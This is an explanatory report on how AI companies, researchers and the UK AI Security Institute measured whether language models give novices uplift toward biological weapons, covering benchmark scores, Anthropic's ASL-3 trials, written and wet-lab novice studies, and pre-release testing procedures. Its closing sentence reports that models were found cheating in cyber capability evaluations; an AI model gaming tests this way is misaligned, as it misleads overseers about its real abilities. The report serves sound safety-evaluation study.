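Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three question sets that companies used most. SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, published it in April 2025. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments, and many include an image. SecureBio wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet and that required practical knowledge virologists rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, which came out the same month, outscored 94% of the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for studying novices.

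The experts' average looks low partly because test-takers score on a question only if they pick all of its true statements and none of its false ones. This marking also turns a moderate advantage on single statements into a large one in the published scores. On a question with five independent statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). At 89% per statement, that rises to about 56%.

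Like other benchmarks, the test cannot measure uplift, but companies used it to decide on safeguards. For Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' score of 22.1%. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed that score, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Ho and Berg counted it as the one common test that was not saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score. Both descriptions are fair, since the test could still track progress but could no longer rule out expert-level knowledge.

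### Anthropic's trials on acquiring a weapon

Anthropic also ran trials with people to find out whether its models had reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

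Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic ran one trial with its own employees and one with contractors from the firm Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The system card does not give the number of participants.

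Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. This time it used only outside participants, in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days. It calls them novices but does not describe their training.

| Trial | Average score, internet only | Average score, internet and model | Uplift ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contractors | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
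| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Nobody in either round wrote a plan without critical failures, although one employee with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%.

Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% would indicate ASL-3 capability. Neither RAND nor OpenAI had set such a threshold for their 2024 studies. Anthropic's threat analysis also suggested that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. From a baseline of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 means an average score of 70%, and Opus 4 was 7 points below that. A ratio of 5 would require an average score of 125%, which, as Ho and Berg pointed out, makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

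The Opus 4 ratio was below the lower threshold, but the groups were too small to show that the true ratio was also below it. Anthropic doesn't say what its ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If they are margins of error on the averages, the interval is wider. Either way, the trial gives strong evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but doesn't settle whether the help exceeded the acceptable amount.

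The ratio also depends on the rubric. Deloitte updated its rubric between the rounds, and that change alone cut the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic kept its threshold at 2.8. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4 would have scored above or below 2.8 under the old rubric.

### How the result fed into the May 2025 decision

In the February system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough from the threshold to keep its ASL-2 safeguards. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, and said it was speeding up work on filters for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after that launch to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them, because it wanted to be ready early and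 to start improving the protections in use.

The results for Opus 4 came after that decision. Anthropic judged the uplift "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out ASL-3, and it released the model under the stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025. It called this a precaution. The company was still studying whether Opus 4 needed the protections and said it might go back to ASL-2 if the model did not.

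The trial therefore did not start the move to stricter safeguards, and a lower score might not have stopped it. Better evidence that the results mattered is Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, under ASL-2 on the same day. But the trial was one of several tests that supported treating the two models differently. On two long virology tasks that the models did by themselves, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Anthropic treated scores under 0.5 as ruling out ASL-3 and scores over 0.8 as indicating it. Outside biosecurity specialists who questioned both models were also more worried about Opus 4. However, on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat the experts on 17, well short of the 27 needed to reach the threshold. Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable.

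This is still about as close as a quick study of AI has come to what Weiss called instrumental use. The study came in time because Anthropic was both its sponsor and the decision-maker, and it published the results the day it released the model. Anthropic had also decided beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result. Its policy called for stronger safeguards unless it could rule the capability out, whereas RAND treated a result that could not exclude some uplift as reassuring.

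The precaution was fairly light. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and it tightened security against theft of the model. The company expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests. As in the earlier value-of-information example, it is reasonable to act on weak evidence when a needless restriction would do little harm.

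### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, published a larger study in February 2026. They name no government or company that requested it. Anthropic released Opus 4, the newest model they tested, halfway through their data collection, so they collected the data around the spring and summer of 2025. Opus 4 was about nine months old by publication. Only 11% of participants had used it, so most of the evidence concerns slightly older models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

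The study defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer computational tasks, usually one each, in a single condition. The study used eight sets of questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The longest task took up to 13 hours.

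Zhang and colleagues report that novices had an adjusted accuracy of about 5% without models and an accuracy of over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. They also say that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure seems to be an odds ratio, since they label the interval as one. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, in line with the reported figure. The interval corresponds to an accuracy of between about 12% and 27% with models, so even its lower end is more than double the baseline. The result is conclusive, as far as the study's design can be trusted.

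Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight question sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The conditions differed somewhat, since experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had what Zhang and colleagues call ample time. But time cannot fully explain the result, because the novices without models did badly.

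The exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task and suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

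The assignment to conditions was not fully random, because the ten people who answered the written questions switched between conditions in a fixed order. Comparing each person's results across conditions accounts for differences in ability. However, someone who learned a method from a chatbot could use it on the next internet-only question, which would make the measured uplift too small. Ten people are also a weak basis for claims about novices in general, however many questions they answer. For the longer tasks, Zhang and colleagues say they assigned conditions at random, but most participants contributed a single result. The headline figure combines results from both designs.

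Participants also knew whether they had a model, which was hard to avoid because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those with only a search engine may have tried less hard, particularly since the participants who worked on site earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. That would exaggerate the uplift. The same pay arrangement gave them little reason to cheat, and the staff who collected the data did not have the answers to most of the question sets. Most questions had fixed answers, so the markers had little room for bias. Low effort probably explains some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it on the virology test, where the scores were 28% with a model and 5% without.

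The study's claim about safeguards is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. But they inferred this from what participants wrote, and someone who didn't mention a difficulty may never have triggered a refusal. The questions were also about knowledge with both good and harmful uses, whereas Anthropic's new filters target a narrow range of weapons information. Few participants used Opus 4, the only main model with those filters.

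### When the model does better without the novice

On most of the question sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who used models. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, and novices with models scored 25.3%. This complicates the concept of uplift, because a novice who had pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer would have scored almost twice as high.

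On questions like these, an uplift study partly measures how willing people are to let the model do the work. More than 80% of the novices with models tried to check the answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. If people learn to rely on chatbots more, measured uplift could rise without any change in the model. Safety thresholds, however, are usually about what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold is about a model's ability to help someone, and novices in a trial may get much less help than the model could give. A small uplift is therefore not reassuring if the model can do the task alone.

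The best model's score exaggerates the help available to novices, though, because the researchers could identify the best model only by marking the answers, and novices have no answer key. For a similar reason, Anthropic used Opus 4's average score on a set of biology questions instead of its best of 30 attempts, since a real attacker wouldn't know which answer was right. The average model is a fairer comparison, and on one test of pathogen knowledge it scored 41.1%, almost the same as the 41.3% scored by novices with models.

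Novices with models outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a general set of very hard questions. But a few participants had found the questions posted online in full, which may have raised their scores, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early.

A study of written tasks can deal with much of this by reporting the model's own score next to the scores of people with and without it. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the physical work, and novices there gained much less from similar models. This was partly because the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary of an analysis by SecureBio and RAND in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

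### Criticism of the companies' tests

Ho and Berg published their review three weeks after the release of Opus 4. They objected to the ambiguity of high benchmark scores and to how little companies disclose. Anthropic had not published its rubric, the range of possible scores or the origin of its uplift thresholds, so outsiders had to take the result on trust. Companies also have an incentive to test too little, since finding a danger means extra work and restrictions. Anthropic still disclosed the most, reporting ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Each company ran its own trials on its own models, so nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trials.

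They also objected that written tests leave out physical obstacles, such as the need for manual skill at the bench and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They thought sceptics might be overstating how much manual skill matters, but that only laboratory trials could settle the point. They still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the evidence was too poor to rule the risk out.

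A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. OpenAI had already run its 2024 study and Meta had tested Llama 3 with people, so the comparison presumably covers only the models that were current in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues criticised the earlier company trials for having only 8 to 10 participants and for testing one model at a time, when a real attacker could consult several. The criticism is fair, but their own written questions also went to only ten people.

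Anthropic addressed sceptics in general, without naming Ho and Berg, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). It conceded that written trials are imperfect proxies for a real attack, but thought they showed a chatbot could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. On physical obstacles, it said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study. It had already explained in the Opus 4 card that some results and thresholds are too sensitive to publish and that it shares the full assessment with outside testers. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the rubric secret, but it doesn't explain why the range of possible scores should be secret. Ho and Berg had specifically complained about the omission of details that would be of no use to an attacker.

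Anthropic also presented its trials as an update to RAND's null result and stressed how much models had improved since 2023. Models had improved, but RAND's teams had used models with safeguards and Anthropic's participants had used models without them, which could explain some of the difference between the two results.

### What the 2026 system cards rely on

Anthropic soon stopped listing the novice acquisition trial among its tests. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial for the next threshold, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, but no acquisition trial. By February 2026, ASL-3 was no longer exceptional, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under it.

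The trials that Anthropic kept used people with more training. In spring 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of that model's card, the virology plans they wrote with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, Opus 4.6, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be noise. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, more than twice the expert average.

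In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on an updated version of that threshold.

For several other models, Anthropic relied on a comparison with a more capable one. In its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that overall the model does not go beyond the company's most capable earlier model. It described Claude Sonnet 5 as less advanced than its larger models and said, with some uncertainty, that the model gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable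 5. Relying on comparisons saves a lot of testing, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to the others.

Companies now also decide which users get which safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a single model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some biology tasks.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in October with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations that has the same trained parameters as the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, all of which, judging by their titles, test the model without a human user. OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below the maximum, because it passed the indicative thresholds on three of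 four evaluations after adjustment for refusals.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of biological risk knowledge and answered 78.3% correctly, just under the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 85.0%, above the threshold. The assumption is generous to the model, but it suits a test meant to err on the side of caution. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% before any adjustment. The two versions of one model were 15 points apart, mostly or entirely because they were willing to answer different questions. OpenAI also acknowledged that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

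The newest system card, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dates from November 2026. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three tests that were new to him. In the first, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In the second, it devises new methods for computational biology. In the third, which is by an outside firm, it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. All three tests are labelled exploratory, and none involves a novice.

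## Trials of novices working in a laboratory

Written tests cannot show whether a novice can do the physical work. Someone who describes a procedure correctly may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are dying. Biologists call know-how learned in the laboratory "tacit knowledge", and sceptics such as LeCun doubted that a chatbot could replace it. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that a plausible account of an experiment can do well on a written test despite a small error that could ruin the actual work. A more direct test was to put novices in a laboratory and count how many succeeded.

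### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory each attempted a three-day procedure with safe materials. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the others only the internet. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research budget, and OpenAI provided access to the model. The paper appeared in December 2025, when o1 was about a year old, and does not give the dates of the fieldwork.

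Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the intended product for three of those with o1 and two of those without. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what the participants could have done alone. With five people in each group, even a one-sided test needs a gap of at least four successes to reach significance, so the pilot could not have settled whether o1 helped.

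The pilot was more useful for showing how chatbots fail in lab work. In an early version, volunteers used a ChatGPT that could take video and audio, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but o1's answers were often so long that they slowed people down. The researchers recommended running one or a few large trials, finding out where models help or mislead people, and turning those points into tests to repeat on each new model.

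### How Active Site ran its trial

By then, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already completed a much larger trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, funded the trial with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. This was probably the laboratory study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from six AI companies, including the three whose models Active Site tested, also helped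 design and run the study. None of this suggests that anyone altered the result, but the companies were more involved in the trial than "independent" would imply.

Active Site defined a novice as someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods involved. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

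An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of general training in using chatbots. They then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The tasks represented stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used low-risk materials and did not combine into a working whole.

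The group with models could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off. RAND's 2024 exercise had not established whether its models lacked the knowledge or had it but did not provide it. Turning off the classifiers removed much of that doubt.

Blinding was unusually careful for a study of this kind. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the scientists who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Two couriers collected the samples, and Active Site combined the two groups' samples into one set before testing them. Four of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

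### The main result and its power

Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began. To succeed, a participant had to complete three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759).

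Nine successes among 153 people are too few to measure an effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more, based on pilot simulations:

| | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
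| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers needed about 75 people in each group to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% power, and they recruited slightly more. The forecast for cell culture without models was nearly right, but cloning and virus production were far harder than expected.

At the success rates observed, the same sample had much less power. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures seem too high because they are close to what the originally planned test would give. Because so few participants succeeded, the team switched to the stricter Fisher's exact test before seeing which group was which. With that test, the power to detect a doubling of the odds was only about 24%. With five successes in the internet-only group, the other group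 would have needed 13, a success rate of 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant. A trial with 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds would need about 440 people in each group.

Active Site designed the trial to detect a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The trial excludes a gain of that size, because the interval for the observed difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. It does not exclude the same gain expressed as a ratio. A rise from 18.8% to 40.4% is a 2.15-fold increase, and the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. The main null result is therefore inconclusive for an official who would act if models doubled the number of novices able to do this work.

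### Results on the separate tasks

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Besides the tasks in the table, 82% of that group passed a warm-up exercise in handling small volumes of liquid, compared with 78% of the internet-only group. A final measurement task was completed by 10% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group.

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 53 participants with models succeeded, compared with 42 without them (risk ratio 1.25, p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had planned both comparisons. They did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task a separate skill. This raises the risk of a false positive, whereas OpenAI's decision to correct for multiple comparisons in 2024 raised the risk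 of missing a real effect. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither cell culture result would meet it.

A planned analysis of timing also favored the group with models, who completed cell culture about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). They typically needed three attempts instead of four. The models probably did help with this task. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture, compared with about 1.8 times for having the models.

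Ability may also explain why anyone completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains the low overall rate by multiplying the chances of success on each task. But multiplying the internet-only group's three rates gives about 1%, far below the 6.6% who completed all three, so the same few people must have tended to do well on every task. The main result is therefore sensitive to how many of these people random assignment put in each group.

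Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got on tasks they did not finish. The registered plan included one intermediate milestone per task, and the group with AI access reached it more often on every task except virus production, where the rates were almost equal. When the team divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI access was ahead on 21 of them. A statistical model gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI access helped people progress. The lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few more persistent people in one group could put it ahead at almost every step.

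### The pooled estimate

Because the planned tests had so little power, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model. They chose the model from four candidates based on how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. They estimate that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. The main outcome's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.

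The Bayesian model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, and it moves each task's estimate towards the others. This pooling turned the observed ratio of 0.79 for the three core tasks together into an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling is sensible if AI models help about equally with all laboratory work, but less reliable if they help with some tasks and mislead people on others, which seems to have happened here, judging from the chat logs.

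The upper limit of 2.62 is decent evidence against a threefold average gain on a typical task, but it does not exclude a doubling. It applies to beginners with four hours of chatbot training and eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, using models from mid-2025. It is weak evidence about people with some training, who can ask better questions and are more likely to spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. They also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did at the bench.

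### Why the computer results were so different

Active Site's main result contrasts with the large uplift on written biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues reported eight days later. As an odds ratio, Active Site's result is about 0.78 (interval roughly 0.2 to 3.0), compared with 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) for Zhang and colleagues. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the true effects were equal, a gap this wide would occur only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably real, although the laboratory estimate is imprecise.

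One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which text conveys poorly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because novices learn technique better by watching. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a second commentary from the University of Virginia, similarly concludes from the two studies that AI is weakening the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

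The results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Cell culture relies heavily on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which trainees usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it was the task on which AI helped most clearly. Cloning involves a lot of planning, such as choosing the right components, and the planners had expected AI to add 27 percentage points. Instead, the group with models did slightly worse. Its members submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no faster to submit a correct one, because the models often recommended the wrong components.

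*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the participants' chat logs for SecureBio and RAND, found that models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Nine days earlier, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) had argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. SecureBio published both articles, so they are not independent. But Hong and colleagues had already reported the errors on cloning, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

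The wrong advice on cloning also casts some doubt on the written tests, because Active Site had chosen the three companies' models partly for their scores on a set of cloning questions. Experts usually write benchmark questions and state the problem precisely. A novice in the laboratory has to work out what the problem is and describe it to the chatbot, and may not notice when the reply is wrong.

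Hong and colleagues suggest that poor elicitation may also have contributed. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, though that share may be too high because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful in cell culture, but the interval for that comparison is wide (odds ratio 0.71 to 2.73 per standard deviation of use). People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The novices on the written tasks also used the models poorly and still improved greatly, so poor elicitation can't explain the whole gap unless it was much worse in the laboratory.

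The choice of tasks and the time limit probably mattered more. Active Site counted only people who completed three long tasks within eight weeks, and unlike questions on a written test, some tasks could not be started until others were done. Participants had to succeed with cell culture before attempting virus production, which took the median internet-only participant about 45 days and left less than two weeks. A real attacker has no such deadline and could continue after a failure.

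The evidence suggests that bad advice and a short timetable held the novices back at least as much as a lack of manual skill. This matters to officials because newer models may give better advice. If lack of manual skill were the main obstacle, the trial's results would stay reassuring for longer.

### When such trials are worth running

Active Site published its results 237 days after the first laboratory session and 180 days after the last. By then, the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were about six and a half months old, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Participants had used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for two weeks or less. For most of the trial, they used models released by May 2025, at least nine months before publication.

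Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first is that a rigorous trial doesn't fit a commercial release schedule. Companies typically plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training, and four new models came out while the trial was running. He therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks still predicted what people could do.

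Righetti limits this proposal to releases that a company can correct afterwards. If a trial finds that a model behind a company's own interface is too helpful, the company can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Trials of open-weight models would have to take place before release, or officials would have to rely on trials of closed models with similar ability.

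His second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, including preparation. By his figures, one leading biology benchmark cost about $0.4 million and another $2.9 million, and developers' models often surpass expert scores on new benchmarks within months. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model is cheap. However, comparing two models with each other would require another group of participants, and the trial would also need more participants to have enough statistical power. At the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, the 880 people needed to detect a doubling of the odds would cost about $11 million, though the true figure would be lower because much of the spending is fixed.

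Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. He wants pilots of these studies to begin now. He also warns that trials may underestimate real risk, since participants are still learning to use AI and outsiders may later build better tools around the same model. He advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Effective filters take months to build, and a company that waited for a result like Active Site's would start more than half a year late.

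Righetti considers the trial very informative even though it found no significant effect, partly because it established how often novices succeed without AI. That baseline is rough, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%, but it shows that the original planning figure of 18.8% was too high. The next team can choose its sample size and tasks accordingly.

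### How people used the result, and what came next

The trial's best-documented effect was on experts' expectations. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecaster they surveyed had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to Righetti, the surprise led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, which is an example of what Weiss calls conceptual use.

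The companies made their main decision before the trial could affect it. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards five weeks before the first laboratory session. Hindustan Times reports that computer tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test influenced AI companies' decisions to add safety measures, and contrasts these tests with Active Site's finding that models were still weak laboratory assistants. Anthropic's later judgement of Claude Mythos 5 shows that it did not treat that finding as grounds to relax its safeguards. That judgement doesn't contradict the trial, which tested models about a year older.

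Commentators saw the result as a reason to run more tests. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for an experiment in which a novice designs the work with AI and trained staff or robots carry it out, as a commercial cloud laboratory might. This would spare the novice the manual steps at which some of Active Site's participants failed. It would not correct a faulty design, although the staff might notice one.

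Active Site has said it will repeat and refine the trial. As of October 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. The closest evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, whose summary graphic shows a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong components and a 2026 model recommending the right ones. If that improvement is general, the low success rate in cloning is no longer a good guide to what novices could do. A repeat of the same size would still have trouble detecting a doubling of the odds unless more people completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots to set realistic success rates, or a longer trial that gives novices time to finish.

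## Government tests of models before release

A laboratory trial like Active Site's is too slow to inform most launches, so governments that want independent evidence before a launch rely on pre-release tests, in which an outside body tests a model before it is generally available. Most of these tests involve few or no human participants. The best-known tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Britain has no major AI developer, so the institute mostly tests American models, by agreement with their developers.

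### How a test runs

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the procedure in detail. Before the institute has the model, staff write the tasks, choose the scoring rules and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and research directors and outside advisers review all of it. Preparing early saves time once the model arrives and makes it harder to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results. Staff cannot fix the exact prompts in advance because they have to adapt them to the model.

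An agreement with the developer then determines what the testers can use. AISI wants the version the public will get and another that answers every request, and it wants to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further. If testers had only the public version, refusals could hide what the model can do, as in RAND's 2024 exercise. The institute also asks for the developer's own test results and a guarantee that the developer will not log AISI's tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train later models on them.

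The testing window is the time between getting access and the launch. AISI planned three tiers of testing to fit windows of different lengths:

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Automated question sets and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
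| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next. The weak point is the first tier, which AISI describes as having low accuracy. If its automated tests wrongly suggest that a model is unremarkable, nobody runs the slower tests that might have found the problem. AISI has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", a similar model that is available earlier, but someone would then have to show that the results carry over to the released model.

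The task suites range from written questions to long exercises in which the model works as an agent, with software that lets it use tools and take many steps by itself. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent attempts a whole attack. Software can mark both by checking whether the agent reached the goal.

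Testers spend much of the testing period on elicitation, which means trying different prompts and building tools around the model to draw out its abilities. They then score it on tasks they did not use for this tuning. They also decide how much computing the model may use. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual computing limits changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it cheats, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

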